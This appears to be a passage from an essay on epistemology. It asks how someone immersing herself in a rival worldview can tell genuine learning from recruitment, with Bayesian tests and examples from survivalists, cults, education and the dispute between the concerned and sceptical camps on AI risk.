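If the group would persuade 60 per cent of visitors when its claims are true and 50 per cent when they are false, the ratio is 1.2. If the sister also starts at 20 per cent, her odds should go from 1:4 to 1.2:4, a credence of about 23 per cent. If the group would persuade only 10 per cent of visitors when its claims are false, instead of 50, the ratio is 6 and her credence should rise to 60 per cent. The woman can do the same calculation before she leaves. If she expects to come back from the first kind of group at 60 per cent, she expects to overshoot by about 37 points.

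Even if she can't estimate both rates, she can work out an upper limit. Her credence after being persuaded should be at most her starting credence divided by her chance of being persuaded, so the more likely she thinks she is to be persuaded, the less being persuaded can raise her credence. If she starts at 20 per cent and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the group will win her over, being won over can't justify a credence above 29 per cent, even assuming the group never fails to persuade anyone of a truth.

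The share of visitors who join, such as the one in ten that Barker found, doesn't show whether their change of mind is warranted. A group that persuades very few people could persuade just as many with a false doctrine. As Garber's rival religions suggest, a prospective visitor can roughly estimate how often a false doctrine would persuade people by looking at how often groups with contradictory doctrines persuade their visitors, since at most one of those doctrines can be right.

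All these calculations treat the fact of being persuaded as the only evidence. That is often all the sister has, since she may know nothing about what happened at the camp. But the woman herself may have brought back the banks' financial accounts, and if they show that the banks are insolvent, it hardly matters how many visitors the survivalists win over. She still has to judge the accounts, though, and if the month at the camp has made her worse at spotting mistakes, that is partly why she trusts them.

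### Dorst on ambiguous evidence

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks that even a predictable shift can be rational. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) uses his own politics as an example. He and an old friend, Dan, were both close to 50 per cent on whether guns make people safer. Then Dorst went to an urban university and Dan started bartending in a rural town, and they could predict which way each of them would move. Dorst came to believe that guns make people less safe. If predictable shifts are irrational, he has to say either that his belief is true but he is irrational to hold it, or that only Dan was irrational, which he regards as special pleading.

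This explains why Dorst wants a different theory, but a person's reluctance to give up a belief isn't evidence that they reached it rationally. His main argument concerns ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that it is hard to know how to respond to. In an earlier abstract, *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian*, he accepts that Reflection is a theorem of every standard Bayesian model. But he argues that these models also imply that rational people can never be unsure whether they have responded rationally, and that real people often should be unsure.

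One of Dorst's examples is a word puzzle. A person sees letters with gaps between them and has to judge whether an English word would fit. She starts out 50 per cent confident that one would. If she finds a word, her confidence goes to 100 per cent. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have missed an easy one. He thinks her confidence should then stay near 50 per cent, because she is unsure what her failure shows.

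Suppose she has a 25 per cent chance of finding a word, and her credence drops only to 47 per cent if she doesn't. Her average credence will then rise to about 60 per cent. Each puzzle still improves her accuracy, because she becomes certain of the truth when she finds a word and her credence moves slightly in the right direction when she doesn't. But if she does 100 puzzles, she can predict that she will come to expect about 60 of them to have answers, although she now expects only 50.

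Dorst thinks arguments often work like this. A skilled advocate makes the evidence for her own side easy to recognise and leaves the evidence for the other side ambiguous. A month with the survivalists could plausibly work the same way. They show their visitor exactly how one bank hid its losses, and nobody helps her work out why another bank is sound. She learns something true about the first bank, but may be too unsure about the second to give its apparent health enough weight.

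*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a LessWrong post, defends the standard rule against Dorst. If the woman in the puzzle knows how good she is at finding words, she can use the rule to work out how far to move. Suppose she finds half of the words that exist. Failing to find one should then lower her confidence that there is a word to 33 per cent, and her average confidence across finding and not finding one stays at 50 per cent. In politics or religion, nobody has a record of how often they find the good arguments on each side, so Dorst is probably right that people can reasonably be unsure how far to move.

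But the woman who foresaw her drift knows something about the total even if she is unsure about each puzzle. When she expects 60 answers, she can remember that she would have drifted to about 60 even if only 50 existed. She should keep the words she has found and become less confident about the rest. Dorst concedes that steps which each look like the best way towards the truth can lead to a predictable drift away from it. His argument is therefore a better defence of someone who drifted without noticing than of someone who predicted the drift and made no allowance for it. It also doesn't defend changes caused by flattery or the fear of losing friends, since no one should expect those to make her more accurate.

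### Ideas a person didn't have beforehand

Briggs assumes that a person can list beforehand everything she might learn. But immersion often teaches people new ideas, and Paul denies that anyone can work out the result of a transformative experience in advance. A woman who joined a consciousness-raising group before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed couldn't have had a credence that her boss was sexually harassing her, at least not in those terms. If she left the group sure that he was, she had no earlier credence to compare with her new one.

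This gap in the averaging rule is real but narrower than it looks. Before she joined, the woman could have asked how likely it was that other women's bosses groped them too, or that her boss would stop if she dressed differently, and the rule applied to those questions. Her new idea helped her see that the answers belonged together, and the other women's stories gave her evidence about the answers.

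A new idea can also change which claim a person is judging. Someone might give 20 per cent to "God exists" while picturing an old man in the sky, then spend a year among theologians who mean something different by "God". If she ends at 60 per cent, she may still think the old man in the sky is absurd and have formed a first opinion about the theologians' God, without tripling her credence in any one claim. The averaging rule doesn't determine what that first opinion should be.

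Still, learning an idea is not evidence that it applies to anything. The Trad Wives taught newcomers to think in terms of "sexual market value", and a woman who had never heard the phrase might start to notice examples of it everywhere. She might also become more confident that husbands leave wives who have careers. She could have stated that claim before she joined, so she should ask what evidence changed her mind.

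### Where the starting view came from

So far the woman's 20 per cent has served as the standard for judging her later credences. But she probably got it from her parents, her school and her friends, much as the survivalists got theirs from one another. It may seem unfair to suspect only the second set of influences.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about this in his own case. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. (The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth also depends on what the world is like.) Cohen suspected that he accepted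 the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to accept it.

Explaining where a belief came from doesn't always discredit it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Where a cause isn't a reason, as in Cohen's case, White thinks any genuine worry comes from something else, such as disagreement from other intelligent people.

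Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks the influence can be worrying in itself, because it can be evidence that a person has made a mistake. She imagines a woman who reads some data in an experiment and becomes convinced that pet therapy helps chronically ill old people. The experimenters then tell the woman that they used hidden images to make half the participants misread the data, and that they can't say which half she was in. She can't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work, so she must have been in the half that wasn't tricked. She has learned that there is a 50 per cent chance she was tricked, which is more than the bare possibility that everyone faces.

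Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken, and that this reason must be independent of the disputed belief and the arguments for it. Cohen had such a reason because he had thought the two universities equally good. If he had known that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic, and that their students followed them like gurus, he might have been entitled to keep his belief. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that people need independent proof of their own reliability before they can believe anything, because nobody could satisfy it.

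The woman should examine her 20 per cent in the same way. If everything she has heard about survivalists came from a newspaper that mocks them, she has an independent reason to think her credence may be too low. That is a good reason to find out more, and perhaps to start at 30 per cent, but the newspaper's bias doesn't make the survivalists' influence any more trustworthy. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence gives someone cause for worry but doesn't justify dropping the belief. Yarandi argues that the person can then have a practical reason to do something about the worry, such as investigating further.

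Doubts about her starting point also matter less than they might seem to when she works out how much being persuaded should change her confidence. If the group persuades people of falsehoods almost as easily as of truths, being persuaded should raise her confidence only slightly, whatever starting point her upbringing gave her. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, for example, it should rise from 20 to 23 per cent, or from 50 to 55.

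### How far the averaging rule reaches

The rule is most useful to someone who can state a claim clearly and estimate fairly well how the group affects its visitors. Few people can do either when they first approach a worldview. The woman's 70 per cent chance of being persuaded is a guess, and if the true figure is 30 per cent, her average on leaving is 25 per cent, close to where she started. A small predicted shift may therefore show only that she guessed badly, though a large one is harder to explain that way.

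Satisfying the rule beforehand doesn't protect her either. She could sincerely expect no change on average, then grow fond of the survivalists and come home convinced. And if she does predict a large shift, she can't use the rule to work out which parts of it to distrust. She may learn a lot about banks while her new friends make her overconfident.

It doesn't apply to changes in what someone cares about. A woman might spend a month among the Trad Wives without accepting any of their claims about men, yet come to care less about her career. She has no credence to average, because she hasn't changed her mind about any fact. She could still ask what changed her feelings. She might have discovered that she enjoys being at home, or the people around her might have influenced her by praising her whenever she said she did.

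## Tests for telling learning from recruitment

Suppose the woman comes home from the survivalists 60 per cent confident that the banks will fail. She feels that she finally understands banking, not that anyone has recruited her. But she might feel this even if everything she picked up that month was false, so she needs some other way to find out what changed her mind.

### Why seeing clearly isn't enough

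Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that people use a feeling of clarity to decide when to stop thinking, since nobody has time to investigate everything fully. This often works, because someone who understands a subject can sort new cases quickly, see how they connect and explain them to others. But a false theory can make all of this easy too. Mark Sargent, who makes flat-Earth films, told CNN that the universe now felt "more manageable". Someone who invents a theory to win followers can make it neater than an honest account, because it doesn't have to fit the facts and only has to satisfy people long enough for them to stop checking.

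This can happen even if nobody intends it. Nguyen once worked at a university that made teachers enter test scores into a database, which linked each class to the department's goals and those goals to the university's "Core Values". Entering the scores gave him a pleasant sense of seeing how everything fitted together, although a multiple-choice test is poor evidence that a class has taught moral reflection.

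Nguyen cites experiments in which people more readily believed statements that were familiar or printed in a legible font. He calls his larger claim, that a sense of understanding ends people's inquiries, a plausible hypothesis that needs more research. Even if that claim is wrong, a sense of understanding would be weak evidence that someone actually understands. Suppose nine in ten people who understand a subject feel that they see it clearly, and so do three in four converts to a neat but false theory. The feeling is then only 1.2 times as likely among those who understand as among the converts.

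He advises being as wary of ideas that explain everything effortlessly as people have learned to be of snacks that taste a little too good. Effortless explanation is a reason to keep checking an idea, but not a reason to reject it, since natural selection is also simple and explains a great deal.

### Education and indoctrination

Universities set out to change how students think, so philosophers of education have had to ask how this differs from indoctrination. Beddor (2023) argues that people can be indoctrinated in science too, contrary to the suggestion that it happens only in politics or religion. In Beddor's example, inmates of an imaginary "Darwinist re-education center" have to recite *The Origin of Species* from dawn, and loudspeakers blare at them every night. Most people would call this indoctrination, even though the inmates would end up believing a true scientific theory.

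The size of the change isn't enough to tell learning from recruitment either. Paul and Quiggin (2021), in *Transformative Education*, describe a successful university education as a transformative experience, in which students learn to think critically, replace some of their concepts and discover new intellectual frameworks. If they are right, someone who comes back from a rival worldview with different standards may have learned something rather than been recruited.

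Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, looks instead at the student's part in the change. A change is her own work if she makes it because she thinks she sees a reason to be different. One example is Bill, who has never cared for classical music but takes a class and listens to a piece every night. He can't yet say what is good about it, but he is trying to find out. Callard calls such people aspirants. They differ from children whose parents have decided what is good for them, and from shoppers who already know what they want.

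This describes Bill well, but it wouldn't help him find out whether he was learning, because a recruit also thinks she sees reasons. Callard told Richard Marshall in an interview that aspirants do work they don't always enjoy, pretend even to themselves that they enjoy it, and close themselves off from some experiences. A newcomer to the Trad Wives' forum might do all of that. Callard also holds that nobody can acquire bad values by aspiring, because "you cannot learn what is not the case". So we would have to know whether a wife's obedience is worth valuing before we could tell whether the newcomer is an aspirant.

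Callard's account of universities is more useful because an outsider can check it. Students can try almost any subject, as well as sport, politics and religion, and nobody expects them to produce anything of value to other people. Professors offer guidance only to those who choose to pursue their subject. Callard switched from physics to classics without leaving college. A guest at Camp K could study only one doctrine, and her hosts hoped she would eventually work for it.

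Another visible sign of recruitment comes from *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022), which defines indoctrination as instilling closed-minded belief through content that condemns anyone who seriously considers the alternatives. The content can be true, and the teaching needn't bypass anyone's reason. The forum's rule that conversations start from an anti-feminist premise comes close to meeting this definition. But a group without such a rule could still win people over by being kind to them.

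These signs help a person judge a place, but people can be recruited even at a good university, as Cohen feared he had been at Oxford. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, argue that a belief's causes can matter directly, not just as reminders that the believer is fallible or that others disagree. If so, the woman has good reason to examine how her own belief arose, which will be much easier if she prepared before she left.

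### Tests to prepare before going in

She can start by writing a dated record of how confident she is in each of the group's main claims, why, and what would change her mind. She can then leave a copy with a friend. The claims should be specific, such as "a large bank will fail within a year" rather than "the system is rotten".

Recording one's beliefs beforehand guards against drift too slow to notice, like that of Luhrmann's magicians, and against the rewritten memories that Snow and Machalek found among converts. The woman may now be sure that she always half suspected the banks. But she recorded 20 per cent beforehand, and gave as her main reason that the government insures deposits. She can then ask why she dropped that reason. She learned something if the survivalists showed her that the insurance fund is nearly empty, but she should be suspicious if nobody mentioned the insurance and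 she just stopped thinking about it.

However, the record doesn't show what caused a change. In the tuition-fee experiment, students who hadn't argued for higher fees still moved almost half as far towards them as students who had. The woman might likewise blame the survivalists for a shift that a month of bad news would have caused anyway. As a rough comparison, a friend with similar opinions who stays at home could keep the same kind of record. The record also leaves out ideas she hadn't yet come across.

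She should also list the friends, income and standing she would lose by changing her mind back, once before she goes and again after she returns. If by the end of the month she has put her savings into gold and taken a job on the survivalists' newsletter, she has strong motives to find their arguments convincing, as Laughead did when he said he couldn't afford to doubt.

Someone who would lose a lot by giving up a belief has a motive to keep it, but that doesn't show that the belief is wrong. A surgeon, for example, would lose her career if she stopped believing in germs, and she is right to believe in them.

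Shields points out in *On the value of changing your mind* (2025) that people are very good at acting as though they care about evidence, and that they fool themselves as well as others. He thinks the best sign that someone does care is that she changes her mind in response to evidence when she is likely to lose something by doing so, because an ulterior motive is then less probable. One of his examples is the historian Diane Ravitch, who spent years promoting standardised tests and the privatisation of public education, including as an official under President George H. W. Bush. After seeing how such policies turned out, she became one of their fiercest critics.

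A convert needs to take some care when applying this test to herself. She may have lost her old friends and gained a dozen new ones in the same week, so she should count both. People also make sacrifices for false beliefs, as Laughead did when he lost a job over his belief that a flying saucer was coming. Shields would say that a sacrifice counts only if the person was responding to evidence, but the convert is trying to find out whether she was. Her sacrifices are better evidence that she is sincere than that she has learned anything.

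Someone who immerses herself in a group's worldview can make it easier to change her mind back by keeping her job, phoning her old friends every week and promising herself not to give the group any money. These precautions also make the other tests easier to interpret, since she has less reason to want a particular result.

Before she goes, she should also set a date for leaving and plan a period without contact with the group, perhaps two months. At the end of it, she should rate the same claims again. Galanti needed only a few days away from Camp K, and a conversation, to remember her objections to the Moonies. If the woman's confidence falls although she has learned nothing new about banks, her new friends were probably sustaining it.

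But people forget facts too, as the Fox viewers seem to have done when they stopped watching CNN, so she should reread her notes before rating the claims. She will also be back among people who think survivalists are cranks, and they will influence her too. Lasting doesn't make a belief better supported, either. Edith Turner still believed in spirits after she returned home, while Evans-Pritchard stopped believing in witchcraft, but that gives us no reason to think spirits are more likely to exist than witches.

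### Tests that can wait until afterwards

Once she is home, the woman can list what she learned, estimate a likelihood ratio for each item, and compare these with how far she moved. She went from 20 to 60 per cent, or from odds of 1:4 to 3:2, so her odds rose by a factor of 6.

Her list might begin like this:

| What she learned | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| One bank's accounts hide large losses | 2 |
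| A former bank regulator shares the group's fears | 1.5 |
| The survivalists are generous and good company | 1 |

Multiplied together, these ratios come to 3, which would raise her credence to only 43 per cent. Then she remembers that the group also forecast a collapse in each of the last two years. If she gives that a ratio of 0.5, the product falls to 1.5 and her credence should be about 27 per cent. Unless she has left something out, the evidence does not support most of her shift.

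Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the items are independent. If the regulator picked out that bank's accounts for her, she has partly counted the same evidence twice. She is also guessing the ratios, after a month that may have affected her judgement. And some learning is hard to list. A radiology student who has learned to see tumours can't turn that skill into a series of facts, so a table like this would make her look like a recruit. Her record of correct diagnoses is a much better test.

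The woman can also ask other people to check her reasons. She writes them out without the survivalists' vocabulary and shows them to a few people who understand banking, don't belong to the group and have nothing to gain either way. A retired accountant would do, but a gold dealer or a bank's press officer wouldn't. She asks how convincing they find the reasons and which step they doubt most. This can expose an argument that persuades only people who already like or trust the person making it.

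Outsiders can be fooled too. Velikovsky's books convinced Alexander, who had no connection with him. It is also hard to know who has a stake. Shields describes researchers whose jobs depend on pleasing a company and who may not realise this affects their work. On some questions, such as whether wives should obey their husbands, hardly anyone is disinterested. The woman might also keep asking people until one agrees with her, so she would do better to choose her readers before she goes.

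Someone who has changed her mind can test whether she still understands her old view by writing a page in its defence. A friend mixes it with pages by people who still hold the view, and others who hold it try to pick out the page by someone who doesn't. If they spot hers at once because it makes them sound naively trusting of authority, she is in no position to say she has outgrown their view.

Real education can cause this kind of loss too. Fairbairn argues in *Epistemic Injustice Through Transformative Learning* that when a discipline's shared ways of thinking are biased, students who adopt them may lose some of their own that they had good reason to keep.

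Passing this test doesn't show that she had good reasons for changing her mind. Shukman passed as a far-right activist for a year without being one, and a recruit with a good memory could imitate her old self just as convincingly. Failing doesn't prove much either if she never understood her old view. Many people who believe that the Earth goes round the Sun would struggle to defend it. The reasons in her dated record would help, because they show how well she could have done on the test before she left.

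Another test is to spend as much time with the other side. After a month with the survivalists, the woman spends a month with people who know the survivalists' claims well and reject them, including some former members. If she returns to all her old beliefs, she has mostly learned that she tends to agree with whoever she is with. If she still holds some of her new beliefs after hearing the best arguments against them, she has more reason to trust those.

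This works less well if the group was an echo chamber. Nguyen points out that a ready-made explanation of why critics disagree is easy to apply, and that this ease produces the feeling of clarity again. The woman should therefore notice whether she is answering the critics' evidence or only explaining why they disagree. She also needn't assume that the truth lies halfway between the group and its critics, and someone who has studied a well-supported view, such as that the Earth is round, needn't spend equal time with people who reject it.

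Finally, she can make dated predictions. The events must lie in the future and be more likely under one worldview than the other. Suppose that a bank has a 70 per cent chance of failing by June if the survivalists are right, and a 5 per cent chance if they are wrong. If it is still open then, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.95, or about 0.32, and her credence should fall from 60 per cent to 32. A prediction that newspapers will laugh at survivalists is useless as a test, because newspapers would do that whether or not the survivalists are right.

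Nguyen discusses the philosopher J. D. Trout, who thinks scientists should largely ignore their sense of understanding and judge a theory by tests such as whether it predicts well. Nguyen replies that this may suit communities that work on a question for generations, but people with limited time need something quicker. This reply is fair when someone has to vote on Tuesday, but the woman can usually wait until June to sell her house.

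His other point is harder to answer. If engineers have a bad theory of bridges, the bridges fall down, but nothing so obvious happens to people with a bad theory of morality. Groups can also explain a failure away, as Dorothy Martin did on the night the flying saucer she expected didn't arrive. The woman should therefore write down in advance what would count as a failure, and ask someone outside the group to judge whether one has occurred.

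### What researchers have tried

Experiments support some of this advice, although the researchers mostly measured how people's opinions change rather than teaching them to diagnose themselves. Babcock and colleagues had the clearest success when they asked negotiators to write down the weaknesses of their own case. This exercise resembles listing the evidence on both sides, or writing a page for the view one has given up. Spamann's reminder and the debaters' bigger prize did not help in this way, and someone who merely asks herself whether she has been fair will probably decide that she has.

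The Fox News experiment comes closest to testing a period with the other side followed by a period away from it, but it wasn't designed to separate what viewers learned from mere influence. The tuition-fee study used something like a dated record.

The other tests are adding up likelihood ratios, consulting disinterested outsiders, defending the old view to its holders and considering what one would lose by changing back. These are reasonable proposals, supported by argument and by individual cases such as Laughead's. Scientists constantly use predictions to test theories, but using them to find out whether a convert has learned something goes beyond that practice.

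### If the immersion has changed her standards

An obvious objection to all of these tests is that the woman has to carry them out with the mind she has now. If the survivalists have taught her to distrust official statistics, she will give their evidence generous ratios, choose readers who share her distrust and think her old reasons naive. She may honestly pass every test and still have been recruited. Schwenkler raised the same difficulty about telling learning from control.

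But some of the tests depend much less on her judgement than others. Reading the 20 per cent figure she wrote down takes no judgement, and checking whether a bank is open or counting the friends she would lose takes very little. People who hold her old view judge whether she can still state it. The list of likelihood ratios depends most on her judgement, because she chooses both the items and the numbers. The choice of outside readers depends on it nearly as much if she chooses them after she returns.

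She can protect the weaker tests by settling more of the details before she goes. For example, a friend could choose the readers, or assign the ratios without knowing what total she hopes for. She could still reject the results by saying that she designed the tests before she understood anything.

Sometimes she would be right to say so. Suppose a creationist writes down before a biology course that if he ever doubts Genesis, the course has corrupted him. After the course, he ought to discard that test. Fixing it beforehand protected it from his teachers' influence, but also built his old mistake into it. A better test is one that he and his teachers would both have accepted at the start, such as whether fossils of a particular kind turn up in rocks of a particular age. If he later wants to discard such a test, he should be able to say what he has learned that shows it was unfair, and a member's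 assurance that outsiders never understand isn't enough.

The tests also apply to the view a person started with. The woman might have lost as many friends by first agreeing with the survivalists as she would now lose by leaving them. People who have never immersed themselves in a rival worldview can also be unable to describe the other side in terms it would accept, and they have usually had less reason to notice this.

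A Trad Wives recruit who has come to believe that wives ought to obey their husbands can't use a dated prediction to test whether she is right. But she can find out whether she believed it before anyone praised her for it, whether she still believes it after two months away, and what she would lose by saying she had changed her mind. She at least knows what she is turning down if she can describe the marriage she used to want in words that the women who want it would accept.

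## Entering either camp in the dispute over AI risk

The Trad Wives' recruit couldn't test her new belief by predicting what would happen by a set date. People who disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe can test some of their claims this way, such as how fast AI will improve. But they may have to wait decades to find out whether the catastrophe happens, and many who study the question closely do so among colleagues who have already made up their minds. The concerned camp thinks the risk is serious, while the sceptical camp thinks it is small or overstated. People in each camp suspect the other side of believing whatever their friends and employers believe.

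### Two essays from April 2025

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is one of the best-known recent statements of the concerned view. They expect companies to automate AI research, which would sharply speed up progress and lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They think this will probably happen within a decade. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably act on human values, a problem called alignment, and they expect other ways of controlling such systems to fail. Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

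The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy gradually as people found uses for them. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. They also doubt that a company could build human-level AI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would slow its development.

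Members of both teams spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) then published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that lists eleven points of agreement. Both teams think alignment is unsolved and that it would be dangerous for a company to improve AI very rapidly in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, arrives and comes into use within ten years.

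This overlap matters to anyone visiting either camp, because evidence that both sides expected can't help her decide which is right. Both teams thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on all the main benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities. A record score therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between their views, even if it terrifies one camp and leaves the other indifferent. She would learn more from seeing AI greatly speed up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world bottlenecks to keep this from producing superintelligence, and they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

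Neither team represents a whole camp. Experts surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. Their median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Some people whom researchers class as sceptics think even a 1 per cent risk is far too high.

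### Friends, houses and grants on the concerned side

Much of the concerned camp grew out of two overlapping communities. Rationalists came together around Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts on how to think better, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that these communities' recruiting and research reinforce each other. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people who consider it the world's most important problem, and win a fellowship to write forecasts that persuade the next student. Even if everyone she meets is honest with her, she might never have a long conversation with a well-informed person who disagrees.

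*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a comment by Peter McCluskey, who took part in a forecasting tournament in 2022. He wrote afterwards that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI was mostly hype. He wasn't ready to explain to them why he disagreed.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere takes AI risk seriously but thinks something has gone wrong when people see catastrophe as all but assured. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) points to selection effects in the arguments that people discover and pass on. Suppose that funders pay fifty researchers to look for ways AI could kill everyone, and nobody to look for mistakes in their work. A visitor would hear many arguments for danger and few replies even if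 the danger were slight. Sempere is also less certain of arguments that have many steps and rely on imperfect concepts. Sempere (2025) complains that some people badly want a particular account of the danger to be right and bend the evidence to fit it.

The philosopher David Thorstad's series *Epistemics*, published on Reflective Altruism, is about how effective altruists form their beliefs. He opens with a passage from Clifford, who warned that believing something on too little evidence gives people a stolen sense of power. That sense of power is probably very tempting for anyone who thinks she belongs to a small group on which the future of humanity depends.

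In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, describes what can happen when such people also live together. Brennan interviewed ten people with links to various groups on the edge of the rationalist community. At one group, Leverage Research, staff shared housing to save money, dated one another, and relied on the organisation for meals, transport and post. Some research groups there came to believe in demons, and some people found themselves helpless in the outside world when they left. This is an extreme case of community capture, but Leverage was best known for its theory of psychology, so its history is better evidence about the dangers of living that way than about why people fear AI.

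Brennan does see a link with AI. People who expect extinction may find it hard to care about ordinary work, and those without the skills for AI safety research may attach themselves to any project that promises to help. This sometimes turns out well. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, a home for talented young rationalists, and he got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to program and now has an ordinary job. Brennan found that groups with goals in the outside world mostly stayed healthy, while those that spent ten hours at a time discussing one another's feelings often didn't. Brennan considers the community as a whole remarkably functional and credits it with warning about AI earlier than almost anyone else.

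In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, a blogger says he used to wonder whether anyone had checked the movement's main ideas carefully. Since getting to know its leaders, and especially since joining the research group Forethought, he has grown increasingly impressed by their decisions. Working with people is a good way to learn how carefully they think, but fondness for them or reliance on them for a salary could also have raised his opinion. Readers can't tell from his testimony how much each of these contributed, though they could check how well the leaders' past predictions have turned out.

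### What sceptics stand to lose

Social pressure can distort sceptics' beliefs too. For a long time, academics had more to lose by taking AI risk seriously than by dismissing it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on AI risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, another researcher, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

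Some of that suspicion may have been sensible, since the communities did recruit. But a graduate student who worried about seeming gullible would have kept quiet whether the arguments were good or bad. So a visitor who heard nobody in her department defend them would have learned very little about the risk.

A financial interest can give someone a motive to agree with each camp about different things. Suppose that an engineer owns $2 million of shares in an AI company. The shares would lose much of their value if governments stopped the company from building more powerful systems, so she has a motive to think that such a ban is unnecessary. But she also has a motive to think that AI will become enormously powerful, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt will happen soon. Her strongest financial motive is to believe that AI will transform the world and that her company can keep it safe. A professor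 known for exposing AI hype has a motive to doubt both claims.

Companies can also influence people who don't work for them. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* quotes AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, a prominent member of the concerned camp, as saying in 2024 that technology companies' lobbyists were pushing researchers and investors, as well as governments, to reject any regulation of AI. He was describing his opponents, so the claim needs independent support, as would a sceptic's claims about rationalists. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that the lobbying changed researchers' minds.

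Both teams have reputations at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor have renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, after their essay, and are expanding the essay into a book. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen became widely known for their scenario AI 2027. But within seven months of publishing it, they had moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Admitting this made their scenario look less likely, so by Shields's standard it is a fairly good sign that they care about the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve similar credit for stating what would count against their view.

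Seeming alarmist about AI may now carry less stigma. *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026) announced that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined a warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The warning was about the economy, so a professor who predicts human extinction may still be seen as strange. If predicting extinction became fashionable, academics would have a new reason, unrelated to evidence, to agree with the prediction.

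### Safety staff inside AI companies

A safety researcher at an AI company may have many colleagues who share her fears, while her salary and stock depend on the company building what she fears. These influences don't cancel out, because they can affect different beliefs. She could still think there is a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe but gradually come to believe, without good evidence, that her employer is making it less likely.

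In CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* (2026), Bengio says that even companies led by people of goodwill have to race, because any that held back would disappear. He was arguing for rules that apply to all of them, not explaining how their staff form beliefs. But every company in the race can tell its safety researchers that it has to stay ahead because its rivals are less careful. This can't be true of all of them, so a researcher who hears it from her employer has only weak evidence that it is true, just as a warm welcome was weak evidence for the doctrines of the groups Ebner joined.

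She would learn more from what the company does when safety would cost it money, such as whether it delays a profitable product because her team asked it to. Before she starts, she could write down what would make her resign. If the company later does one of those things and she stays, she should be able to explain, without mentioning her shares, why it wasn't a good reason to resign after all.

Outsiders shouldn't dismiss her opinion just because she is paid. She may have seen experiments on models that the company hasn't released, which outsiders could check if the company let them. Kokotajlo stayed worried after he left OpenAI, so a salary there can't be what keeps him worried. But he went on to help lead a nonprofit whose work depends on the same worry.

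### Eight weeks of arguing with the other side

The closest thing to an experiment on entering the other camp took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute had already brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months and neither materially changed the other's views. Critics suspected that many participants hadn't engaged properly with the arguments for AI risk.

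Rosenberg and colleagues therefore tried again with 22 people and much more support. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The eleven concerned participants included AI safety researchers, and Rosenberg's team began recruiting this group by asking for recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk beforehand, and most attended question sessions with experts who worry about it. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

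The two groups hardly converged. The median sceptic initially put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and ended at 0.12 per cent. The median concerned participant went from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4, a change they could have noticed without meeting any sceptics.

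Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. In a survey at the end, each group's list of the other side's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. So people can read a rival camp's essays, argue with its members for weeks and describe its case accurately without coming to believe it.

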